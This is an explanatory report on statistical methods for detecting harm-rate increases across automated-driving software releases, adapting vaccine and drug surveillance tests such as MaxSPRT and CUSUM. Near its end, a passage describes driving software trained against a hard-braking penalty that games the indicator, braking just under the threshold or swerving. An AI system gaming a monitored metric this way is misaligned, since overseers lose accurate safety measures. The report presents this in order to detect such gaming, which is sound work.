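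*An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms* (2009) compared the PRR with the gamma-Poisson method behind the EBGM, using American reports on 35 drugs. The researchers counted an alert as supported if the reaction appeared in later drug labels, medical papers or other reference sources, even if the evidence that the drug caused it was weak.

| | PRR | Gamma-Poisson method |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3,616 | 763 |
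| Supported alerts | 296 | 89 |
| Share supported | 8.2% | 11.7% |

The PRR found 207 more supported reactions than the gamma-Poisson method but produced 2,853 more alerts. Both methods used their usual thresholds, so the difference may come more from the thresholds than from the formulas. Some unsupported alerts could also have pointed to real harms that nobody had yet confirmed.

These results do not translate directly to crash reports, because drug databases cover thousands of products, which gives the analyst a varied comparison group, while a crash database may cover only a few developers. The European Medicines Agency recommends testing a system on the database where it will be used. NHTSA could take past recalls for specific driving faults, run the analysis on the reports available in each month before the recall, and count how many faults the analysis would have found early and how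 many false alerts staff would have had to investigate.

### How researchers misuse it

Disproportionality analysis is easy to do badly because anyone can download the data and calculate the ratios in minutes. Fusaroli and colleagues blame open databases, simple formulas and large language models for an "explosion" of studies that use this method alone to draw causal conclusions. They call the practice questionable at best. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or used the results to compare the safety of drugs.

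Publicity can also produce a high ratio, as it did for autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a fraudulent paper claimed a link. A ratio below 1 does not prove that a product is safe, because it may be low only because people underreport the harm, reports about another product mask it, or the product causes many other harms.

In response, 34 specialists agreed on a 14-item checklist called READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that the checklist covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one. A later commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the checklist's practical value in reducing false positives "speculative" until somebody tests it. A checklist should at least help readers see which comparison group the researchers chose and how they removed duplicates.

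### When the method suits a fleet

Researchers have used disproportionality analysis outside medicine. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied it to cosmetics and checked how much the main signals depended on one or a few products. The same calculation would work equally well for crash reports, but the results are useful only under certain conditions.

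The method works best when a fault causes one distinctive kind of crash, such as driving into parked fire engines, and the reports include the software version but not the mileage. Much of the data NHTSA receives under the Standing General Order comes in this form. NHTSA staff could run the analysis every month and read the full narratives behind each alert. An alert like the one in the worked example would require reading 12 reports.

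This method is much less suitable for databases built from news stories, such as the AI Incident Database. Journalists choose stories partly by the kind of harm, so the share of entries about self-harm or discrimination reflects what they find newsworthy. Underreporting therefore differs between kinds of harm and does not cancel out. Complaints that owners send to a regulator are a better source, provided the form has a field for the version number and the analyst compares releases from the same months.

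A developer that knows its own mileage has little reason to use these ratios. It can test whether the crash rate itself has risen, which would also reveal a release that makes every kind of crash more common.

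## Testing whether the harm rate has risen from one release to the next

Testing whether crashes per mile have increased since the last release takes fairly simple arithmetic. But serious crashes are rare, and a developer will often replace a release before its cars have driven far enough to reveal even a large increase.

### How much a count varies by chance

If a fleet has a true rate of λ injury crashes per million miles and drives m million miles, it will have μ = λm injury crashes on average. If one crash doesn't make another more likely, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k crashes is:

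P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The IIHS study of robotaxis provides a realistic base rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 14 Waymo crashes with a known injury in about 50 million driverless miles, or 0.28 per million. Even with that many miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.47, so its upper end is about three times the lower. Another seven crashes had reports that didn't show whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the rate would be 0.42.

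Real crashes are not fully independent, since one icy morning can cause several. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat wider than the Poisson interval.

An upper limit on a fleet's crash rate can be estimated even if the fleet has had no crashes. If the true rate is λ crashes per million miles, the probability of driving n million miles without a crash is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n crashes per million miles, which statisticians call the rule of three. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 test miles in Europe without a collision attributed to FSD, so the upper limit on its rate of such collisions is 3/0.793, or 3.8 per million miles. That is about three times Waymo's rate for all crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

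### How many miles it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose a developer knows that the old release had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, and wants about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 32 million miles on the new release, it would expect 9 crashes at the old rate and 18 at double that rate. If it raises an alert at 15 or more crashes, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting a doubling is 79%.

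Smaller increases take much longer to detect. Each row below gives roughly the same chances of detection and false alarm.

| True rate, compared with the old one | Crashes expected at the old rate | Miles needed | Alert at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30 | 107 million | 40 crashes |
| 2 times | 9 | 32 million | 15 crashes |
| 3 times | 3 | 11 million | 7 crashes |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 1.1 million | 2 crashes |

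A release that runs for only 2 million miles would have 0.56 injury crashes on average at the old rate. Two crashes are too few for an alert, because chance would produce two or more 11% of the time at that rate, so the developer needs three. If the release had doubled the rate, it would reach three crashes only about 10% of the time. The rate would have to be nearly eight times as high for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

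Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024. At that pace, 2 million miles take two and a half weeks and 32 million take almost ten months. Waymo's fleet has grown a lot since then, so both distances now take less time.

A large fleet helps a great deal when the harm is fairly common. Tesla's FSD drove about 5 million miles a day in 2025, with 0.20 major collisions per million miles, so Tesla could detect a doubling of that rate in about nine days. For a type of crash 100 times rarer, the same test would take more than two years, and Tesla would have replaced the software many times by then.

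In practice, the developer also has to estimate the old rate. It can do this by looking at how the crashes divide between the two releases. If the rates are equal, the chance that any given crash happened on the new release is the new release's share of the total miles. For two releases with equal mileage, detecting a doubling of the crash rate this way takes roughly 64 million miles on each, twice as many as when the old rate is known.

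For example, Waymo reported that its driverless cars had 6 injury crashes in about 9 million miles in 2023 and 8 in about 40 million in 2024. If the rate had not changed, 2023 should have had about 19% of the 14 crashes, its share of the miles, which is fewer than three. Six or more would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the rate fell, although the mix of cities Waymo drove in also changed.

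### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single check, but few developers would wait ten months before looking at their crash data. Suppose the developer checks after 11, 21 and 32 million miles, when it expects 3, 6 and 9 crashes, and raises an alert at 7, 11 and 15 crashes respectively. Each check has a 3% to 4% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one across all three is about 8%. A developer that kept checking this way forever would eventually get a false alarm even if the rate never changed.

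Sequential tests allow repeated checks by setting a higher bar at each one, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays within a limit. Silva and Kulldorff compared schedules for such tests on vaccines and drugs, and concluded that a safety system should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

### Three sequential tests

The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, describe its use for drugs. For a fleet, it works as follows:

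1. The analyst chooses an increase to look for, R, such as 2 for a doubling.
2. Every week, the analyst adds up the crashes so far, c, and the number expected at the old rate, μ.
3. The analyst calculates the log-likelihood ratio, LLR = c × ln R − (R − 1) × μ. A positive value means that the data fit the increase better than they fit the old rate.
4. The analyst raises an alert if the LLR reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], and stops the test without an alert if it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of missing the increase.

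With R = 2, α = 5% and β = 20%, each crash adds 0.69 to the log-likelihood ratio, each expected crash subtracts 1, and the limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

The result depends on R. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), a researcher who helped build the CDC's rapid surveillance recalls that the SPRT gave opposite answers about a new childhood vaccine, depending on whether the team tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. Suppose 100 cases were expected and 120 occurred. With R = 1.2, the LLR is 120 × 0.182 − 20 = 1.9, which favours an increase. With R = 2, it is 120 × 0.693 − 100 = −16.8, which strongly favours no increase.

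The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. That is simply c/μ, so the formula becomes:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ) if c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

This gives the test more freedom to fit chance patterns, so it needs a higher limit. The analyst must also set in advance the number of expected events at which the test stops. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact limits, such as 3.29 for a test that stops at 20 expected events and requires at least three actual events before an alert.

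Without a minimum number of events, MaxSPRT can raise an alert after a single early event. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a few events before an alert can make the test both more powerful and faster on average, and they suggest a minimum of three to six.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits a fleet in which a problem may begin at any time. It adds each week's evidence to a running score but never lets the score fall below zero:

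Sₜ = max[0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ × ln R − (R − 1) × μₜ]

xₜ is the number of crashes in week t, and μₜ is the number expected that week. In this test, a long period with fewer crashes than expected can't offset a later increase and hide it.

Suppose a fleet drives 2.5 million miles a week, and 0.7 injury crashes are expected over that distance. When testing for a doubling of the crash rate, we can simplify the formula by dividing it by ln 2. Each week's running total is then the previous total plus the week's crashes minus 1, or 0 if the result is negative. The table shows all three tests applied to invented data in which crashes increase from week 6.

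| Week | Crashes | Total crashes | Total expected | SPRT (alert at 2.77) | MaxSPRT (alert at 3.29) | CUSUM (alert at 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | −0.72 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | −0.04 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 4.9 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 3 |
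| 8 | 3 | 11 | 5.6 | 2.02 | 2.03 | **5** |
| 9 | 3 | 14 | 6.3 | **3.40** | **3.48** | 7 |

The CUSUM raises an alert in week 8, a week before the other two, because the quiet weeks at the start do not lower its total. The SPRT nearly misses the problem. If week 6 had also passed without a crash, the LLR would have dropped below −1.56 and the analyst would have stopped testing.

A CUSUM has no planned end, so its limit sets the average time between false alarms rather than the total chance of one. With a limit of 5, this fleet would have a false alarm about once every 225 weeks. If the crash rate doubled, the chart would take about 11 weeks, or 28 million miles, to raise an alert. The three tests have different false-alarm rates, so the one-week difference in the table does not show which is best.

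Kulldorff and Silva's results, converted to miles at 0.28 crashes per million miles, show how MaxSPRT performs when monitoring ends at 20 expected crashes (71 million miles) and a signal requires at least three observed crashes.

| True rate, compared with the old one | Chance of an alert | Average miles before the alert, when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 31 million |
| 2 times | 94% | 24 million |
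| 3 times | Almost 100% | 9 million |
| 4 times | Almost 100% | 5 million |

Kulldorff and Silva argue that drug and vaccine monitors should prioritize an early alert over finishing early when there is no problem, because extending surveillance by a few months is easy and cheap. This reasoning applies much less to a fleet, because the developer can't extend surveillance of a release once no car is running it.

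### When the plan or the data change

MaxSPRT requires a fixed plan, which is awkward for developers because they may not know how long a release will last. In slides from 2024, OHDSI, a group that studies health records, calls this requirement "very inconvenient" and proposes a Bayesian method instead.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, offer another solution. The two Netflix researchers wanted to detect increases in events such as support calls or crash reports after a software change. Their test can run indefinitely, and the analyst can check it at any time. It averages the likelihood ratio over many possible changes in the rate. In its simplest form:

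M = c! × e^μ / (1 + μ)^(c+1)

The analyst raises an alert when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the invented run, M is only 5.3 in week 9. Another three crashes in week 10 would bring it to 22. The alert is delayed because the test has no fixed end date and also looks for decreases.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) also compares two groups running at the same time, which software companies call a canary test. It describes using sequential tests to end the comparison as soon as the new version performs worse. If the developer gives the new release to randomly chosen cars, storms and holidays affect both groups alike. But if only a tenth of the fleet has the new release, the whole fleet must drive about 320 million miles before that tenth has driven 32 million.

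Sequential tests also assume that the counts used in earlier checks won't change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". Late crash reports often change earlier counts, so the developer should allow for reporting delays before each check.

### How a vaccine signal changed policy

In 2005 the FDA licensed MMRV, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. Every week, the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink used MaxSPRT to compare the number of cases of six kinds of illness in vaccinated children with the number expected from past records. It set the limit for raising an alarm so that the chance of a false alarm for seizures would stay below 5% over several years.

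The system produced a signal for seizures caused by fever after about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007. According to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, the preliminary data suggested that the risk seven to ten days after vaccination was about twice as high as when the measles-mumps-rubella and varicella vaccines were given separately on the same day.

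The researchers then checked whether the signal was real. They found usable medical charts for 451 of the 491 possible seizures after either option, and 87% of those charts showed a seizure with fever. They also compared the same children's risk at different times after vaccination, which removes lasting differences between children. With data on 83,107 children who had received MMRV, the risk was 1.98 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

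The researchers reported the early results to the government's vaccine advisory committee in February 2008. The committee then withdrew its preference for MMRV over separate injections, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*. ASTHO's *Downstream Effects of CDC Adopting ACIP Recommendations for COVID-19 and MMRV Vaccines* reports that CDC later adopted a recommendation for separate vaccines in children under four.

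This success was not typical. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the system produced ten signals in three years, nine of them false. The system tracked five to seven illnesses for each of five vaccines, which made 25 to 35 tests. If each test had a 5% chance of a false signal, chance would explain only one or two. The others are more likely to have come from problems that a sequential test can't correct. Yih and colleagues list several, including inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded illnesses and poor comparison groups.

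Davis reports that in the system's early trials, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what researchers expected. The health plans had probably begun recording seizures more completely over time, which made the newer vaccine look worse. After the team adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

A fleet developer therefore needs to adjust the expected count for the differences in roads, places and crash detection described earlier. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 rapid vaccine-monitoring systems and found that only 75% of the studies dealt with such differences. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats these differences as a separate problem from repeated testing, and MaxSPRT solves only the problem of repeated testing.

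### Restarting the clock or pooling releases

The MMRV vaccine stayed the same during the 18 months it took for the signal to appear, but a fleet might go through many releases in that time. Its developer could start a new test for each release or treat all the releases as one product.

Suppose a developer ships 16 releases, each of which drives 2 million miles. At the old rate, they would have about 9 injury crashes over the combined 32 million miles. The developer could test each release separately and raise an alert at 4 crashes, pool all the releases and raise an alert at 15, or run both tests with a stricter limit of 5 for individual releases. All three plans have about a 4% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

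| What really happened | Separate tests | One pooled test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Every release has twice the old rate | 36% | 79% | 79% |
| One release has ten times the old rate, and the others are unchanged | 82% | 43% | 71% |

Restarting the test at each release loses more than half the power to detect a lasting doubling of the crash rate, because it discards the evidence from earlier releases. Pooling data across releases misses most cases of a single very bad release, because it averages that release's crashes with those of 15 normal ones. A pooled test may also raise the alert long after the developer has replaced the bad release.

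Running one test on each release and another on the whole product line is a good compromise. Together they detect a lasting doubling of the harm rate as often as the pooled test does, and a single bad release almost as often as separate tests do. The release test should restart from zero with each update, while the product-line test should keep accumulating data across updates. A CUSUM works well for the product line because it can respond to a problem that begins with the tenth release.

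The line clock also needs a fixed baseline. If each release has a crash rate 5% higher than the last, comparing neighbouring releases is unlikely to reveal the increase, but the rate will have doubled after 15 updates. The developer should therefore keep comparing the line with the same reference period, and change that period only for a stated reason, such as a new definition of injury.

### Sharing evidence between releases

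A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating releases as unrelated and treating them as identical. It assumes that each release has its own crash rate, but that these rates come from a common distribution. If that is a gamma distribution, like the one behind the EBGM, the estimated rate for one release is:

estimate = (a + crashes) / (b + million miles)

The analyst fits a and b to the record of earlier releases. The ratio a/b is the average harm rate across those releases, and a large b means that their rates have usually been close together.

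Suppose the average is 0.28 crashes per million miles, with a = 2.8 and b = 10, and a new release has 3 crashes in 2 million miles. Its raw rate is 1.5 per million, more than five times the average, but is based on only three crashes. The model's estimate is 5.8/12, or 0.48. The data raise the probability that the release's rate is at least double the average from about 7% to about 31%. That does not prove a fault, but a developer might reasonably stop sending the release to more cars while engineers read the three crash reports.

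The answer depends on b. If earlier releases had been very similar, with a = 28 and b = 100, the same three crashes would produce an estimate of only 31/102, or 0.30, because the earlier data would largely outweigh them. Giving new crashes so little weight is reasonable for a minor update but dangerous for a major rewrite, which may have little in common with earlier releases. The developer should allow for more variation in major releases, and decide which ones count as major before seeing their crashes. With only a few earlier releases, the analyst can't estimate b well and should report results for several values of it.

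### Budgeting false alarms across harms and places

A developer that tracks 6 kinds of harm in 10 cities runs 60 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year, the developer should expect three false alarms a year. Running both a release clock and a line clock, each at 5%, would double that to six.

The simplest way to limit false alarms across all 60 tests is to divide the 5% by 60, so that each test has a false-alarm chance of about 0.08%. But detecting a doubling of the crash rate would then take about 23 expected crashes instead of 9, or roughly 80 million miles in a single city.

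The budget need not be split equally. A developer could give a large share to pedestrians struck and a small share to damaged bumpers, because missing an increase in pedestrians struck would be much worse. It could also test each harm across all cities and all harms combined within each city. That reduces 60 tests to 16, though it may miss an increase in one kind of crash in a single city. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, similarly warn that a medical model's average performance can hide a decline for some patients.

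A developer can also limit the share of its alerts that are false, rather than the chance of any false alert. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for medical AI, including e-BH, which can use Lindon and Kallus's M from every test. With 60 tests and a 10% limit on the average share of false alerts, a single alert requires an M of at least 600 (60/0.1). If five tests have high Ms, the requirement for each is only 120 (600/5). This suits a bad release that causes several kinds of harm at once, because each high M lowers the threshold for the others.

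Whichever method it uses, the developer should work out how many alerts its staff can investigate before setting the limits that trigger them. For example, a team that can properly examine 12 alerts a year should not choose limits that will produce 40.

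## Using near misses, takeovers and drift tests as earlier warnings

Events such as hard braking are more common than injury crashes and tend to rise with them, so developers can use them as an earlier warning of a dangerous release. Other high-risk industries build near-miss reporting into their monitoring, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### What a useful indicator must do

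At 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, a developer needs about 32 million miles to detect a doubling of that rate. If near misses are 100 times as common and also double, the developer can detect the change after about 320,000 miles. But if near misses rise by only 10% when injury crashes double, the developer needs about 23 million miles (640 expected near misses), which removes most of the advantage over counting injury crashes.

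*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes to study distracted driving. Near-crashes should have similar causes to crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. For a fleet-trained system, the relationship between near-crashes and crashes also has to hold after retraining. A new release might have fewer near-crashes but more crashes for each near-crash.

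A developer can check whether near misses predict crashes by comparing past releases to see whether those with more near misses later had more crashes per mile. With only ten or so releases to compare, the evidence will be weak, so it is safer to use an indicator to decide what to investigate than to declare a release safe.

### Time-to-collision and hard braking

Time-to-collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car doing 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one doing 5, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the time-to-collision is two seconds. A monitor can count how often the time-to-collision falls below a chosen limit.

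According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), researchers don't agree on what that limit should be, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper describes such measures as reliable for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for calculating crash risk. Some researchers estimate that risk by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to the point of contact, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which is hard to check.

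The number of near misses per crash also varies between studies. In the 100-Car study, instruments recorded about 2 million miles of ordinary driving around Washington, DC. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* extracted 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from this data, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. SHRP 2, a later study at six American sites, recorded about 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes, or about 3.5 per crash, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). Definitions may explain part of the difference. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers use different thresholds and so get different counts from the same driving. A developer therefore can't borrow another study's ratio and should keep its own definition of a near miss fixed across releases.

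Hard braking is easier to measure because a phone or a wheel-speed sensor can detect it. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) reports that research generally supports it as a substitute measure for crashes. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1*, however, describes the link between crashes and last-second evasive manoeuvres as something researchers assume.

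Li and colleagues tested that link on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. They compared about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years with hard braking in September 2025 by cars using Google's navigation through Android Auto. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. One merge between two busy freeways near San Francisco had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for California freeways.

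After the researchers adjusted for road type, lanes, ramps and bends, stretches with more hard braking still had more crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a stretch with twice the hard-braking rate had about 17% more crashes in Virginia (2^0.23 = 1.17) and only 1.4% more in California.

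This is good evidence that hard braking helps to find dangerous roads, but much weaker evidence about software, because the study compared places rather than software releases. The crash data also came from earlier years than the braking data, so the link between them can only reflect things that change slowly, such as road layout.

Hard braking is also a weak warning when software is driving, because the software brakes for hazards it detects. A release that fails to detect cyclists may hit one without braking. If the same release also stops braking for shadows, its hard-braking rate will fall even though it has become more dangerous. Time-to-collision has the same problem if the car calculates it only for objects its own software has detected. The developer can reduce this problem by processing recordings from every release with one fixed measuring program, preferably one that doesn't share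 a model with the driving software.

### Takeovers

Takeovers are common, and many of them prevent something dangerous. But their number depends on the driver as well as the software:

takeovers = failures × share the driver catches + unnecessary takeovers

In this invented example, three different new releases all halve the takeover rate. The figures are per 100,000 miles.

| | Failures needing a takeover | Caught by the driver | Missed by the driver | Unnecessary takeovers | All takeovers |
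|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 100 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 200 |
| Better software, equally attentive drivers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 100 |
| Same software quality, less attentive drivers | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Better software, much less attentive drivers | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Missed failures, the ones that can become crashes, halve in the first case and quadruple in the second. In the last case they triple even though the software has improved, because drivers have come to rely on it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of effect as likely.

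To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a separate measure of drivers' attention. The developer could use a cabin camera to record where drivers look, or measure the delay between a hazard becoming visible and the takeover. If takeovers fall while that delay grows, it is doubtful that the system has improved.

The estimated share of takeovers that prevent a crash depends on which takeovers a company counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five reported manual takeovers prevented a collision. In Waymo's 2019 Phoenix data, fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers led to contact in simulation. The software and the years differ, but the bigger reason for the gap is probably that the second figure includes every takeover, however routine.

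*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California crash reports with companies' yearly takeover reports for 2015 to 2019 and found 41 crashes that followed a takeover. In 19 of them the operator had taken over as a precaution, and the study traced none of the 41 takeovers to a fault in perception, hardware or software. Some takeovers in the crash reports were missing from the yearly reports. With so few cases and no standard terms for causes, these records are weak evidence of whether a company with more takeovers has worse software.

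California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped its yearly takeover reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies testing with a driver must instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. This removes many routine takeovers from the count, but the company has to decide whether a driver who braked for a pedestrian the software hadn't detected was responding to a malfunction or just being careful.

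Even a consistent takeover rate would be a poor predictor of the next release. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe, because one update can reverse a long improvement. The forecast wouldn't reflect the change until failures began.

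### Violations, complaints and written accounts

Human drivers with more traffic convictions tend to have more crashes, but there seems to be no published test of whether a software release that breaks more traffic rules later has more crashes. California's new police notices could eventually make such a test possible. Inside Global Tech reports that manufacturers must respond to a notice within 72 hours. Companies must also report mileage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which would allow rates per mile to be calculated.

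Some violations are worth counting even if they don't predict crashes. Monitoring that counted only violations with a proven link to crashes would have left out Waymo's school-bus fault.

Publicity makes the number of complaints unreliable as a warning sign, and the evidence that complaints predict crashes consists mostly of individual cases. Complaints are useful mainly for their detail. If ten drivers independently describe the car drifting towards the kerb after a bridge, engineers have something specific to look for.

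A developer with thousands of comments can have a language model sort them by type of failure. The developer should check a random sample by hand and use the same model for every release. If it upgrades the model, it needs to sort the old comments again, or a change in sorting could look like a change in driving. Sorting can't recover facts that people left out. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's reports on AI devices had many missing fields, and that the information in them was often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

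### Tests for drift

The indicators so far come from events on the road. A developer can also test whether the data going into a model have changed, or whether its answers have become less accurate. Dolin and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper on clinical AI that these two changes need separate statistical tests.

They distinguish three ways in which data can shift:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. A hospital may begin treating older patients, or a fleet may expand into a snowy city.
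- In label shift, the mix of right answers changes. Flu becomes more common in winter, for example.
- In concept drift, the same input now calls for a different answer. If a state began requiring cars on the far side of a divided road to stop for school buses, the camera images would look the same but the correct response would change.

A shift in the inputs doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Suppose a model identifies 99% of objects correctly by day and 95% at night, and the share of night driving rises from 20% to 40%. A drift test on a large fleet's data would detect that shift almost at once, but overall accuracy would fall only from 98.2% to 97.4%. If the model were equally accurate by day and night, accuracy wouldn't fall at all. By contrast, the school-bus law would make performance drop with no change in the images.

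For this reason, Dolin and colleagues test performance against a tolerance, τ, chosen in advance. If M₀ is the model's accuracy before deployment and M₁ its accuracy now, the test raises an alert only when the data give strong evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ. A second test checks whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the extra night driving would not count as harmful.

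Measuring accuracy requires labels (the right answers), which are expensive. A developer needs roughly 3,000 labelled examples from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 98% to 97%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In one of two methods Dolin and colleagues propose for using fewer labels, an algorithm chooses which cases experts should label, concentrating on those most informative for the test. They cite research showing that this can increase a test's power without increasing false alarms, provided the test accounts for how the algorithm chose the cases.

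The other approach is to use a substitute for the right answer that is easier to get, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days when the real outcome is known only after 90. A car's later, closer view of an object could provide a label for its first, distant view. But substitutes contain errors and can become less accurate over time. If the same model interprets both of the car's views, it may make the same mistake twice.

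The paper also proposes a test for local failures. The analyst marks each prediction right or wrong and tests whether the joint distribution of conditions and correctness has changed. This can detect a model that has become less accurate at night and more accurate by day, even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

Dolin and colleagues prefer these tests to three alternatives. Continuous learning adapts quickly but needs frequent labels and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened but not which patients it affected. Conformal methods, which track how uncertain a model's predictions become, may raise an alert only after performance has dropped. These objections are reasonable, but the paper leaves important problems with its own approach unsolved, including how to find the affected groups and detect gradual decline.

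Tests of the model alone also leave out the people using it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* makes this criticism of current monitoring and cites a study of how eye-screening software affected nurses' decisions in Thai clinics. Monitoring of Level 2 cars likewise needs to cover how the system affects the driver's decisions.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues say that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of those summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

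The figure therefore measures only what the public documents mention, and a prospective study is narrower than a plan. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in the summary, while others may have described studies they never finished. *The illusion of safety* says outsiders can see little of how manufacturers carry out this surveillance. The 9% is good evidence of poor disclosure, but it doesn't show that the other 91% of devices go unmonitored.

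### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can stop measuring safety once a developer trains the software to improve that indicator. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash for every 2,000 hard brakes. The developer penalises hard braking in training, and the next release brakes hard 60% less often. If injury crashes per mile haven't changed, there is now one injury crash for every 800 hard brakes. Anyone still using the old ratio would wrongly conclude that injury crashes had fallen by 60%.

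The software could record fewer hard-braking events by leaving more room, which would be a real improvement. It could also do so by braking just below the threshold that defines hard braking, or by swerving instead. If the threshold is 4 metres per second squared, a sudden cluster of events at 3.9 would be suspicious. The developer should look at the whole range of braking, along with measures that the software was not trained on.

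Choosing between finished models can have a milder form of this effect. If engineers build 20 candidates and release the one with the fewest hard brakes in testing, they will partly select for models that got lucky or that reduce hard braking without driving more safely. Regulation can add to the pressure, since California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to submit 12 months of data on braking events. The company then has a reason to reduce those events whether or not its cars become safer. Zhao and colleagues raised the same concern about takeover rates.

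### A sealed archive and a random sample

To measure safety fairly, a developer needs data that it never uses for training, such as a sealed archive of incidents. A computer might randomly assign about one in five incoming incidents to the archive before any engineer sees them. Recordings of the same event must stay together, because a near-copy in the training data would make the test too easy. A separate team then runs each candidate release on the archive in simulation and gives the engineers only the overall results.

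Suppose a release handles 90% of the incidents it was trained on but only 60% of 200 sealed incidents kept out of training. The 60% figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, better predicts how the release will handle similar incidents on the road. The sealed archive becomes less useful if engineers test dozens of candidates on it and keep the highest scorer, so the developer should limit the number of tests and keep adding new incidents.

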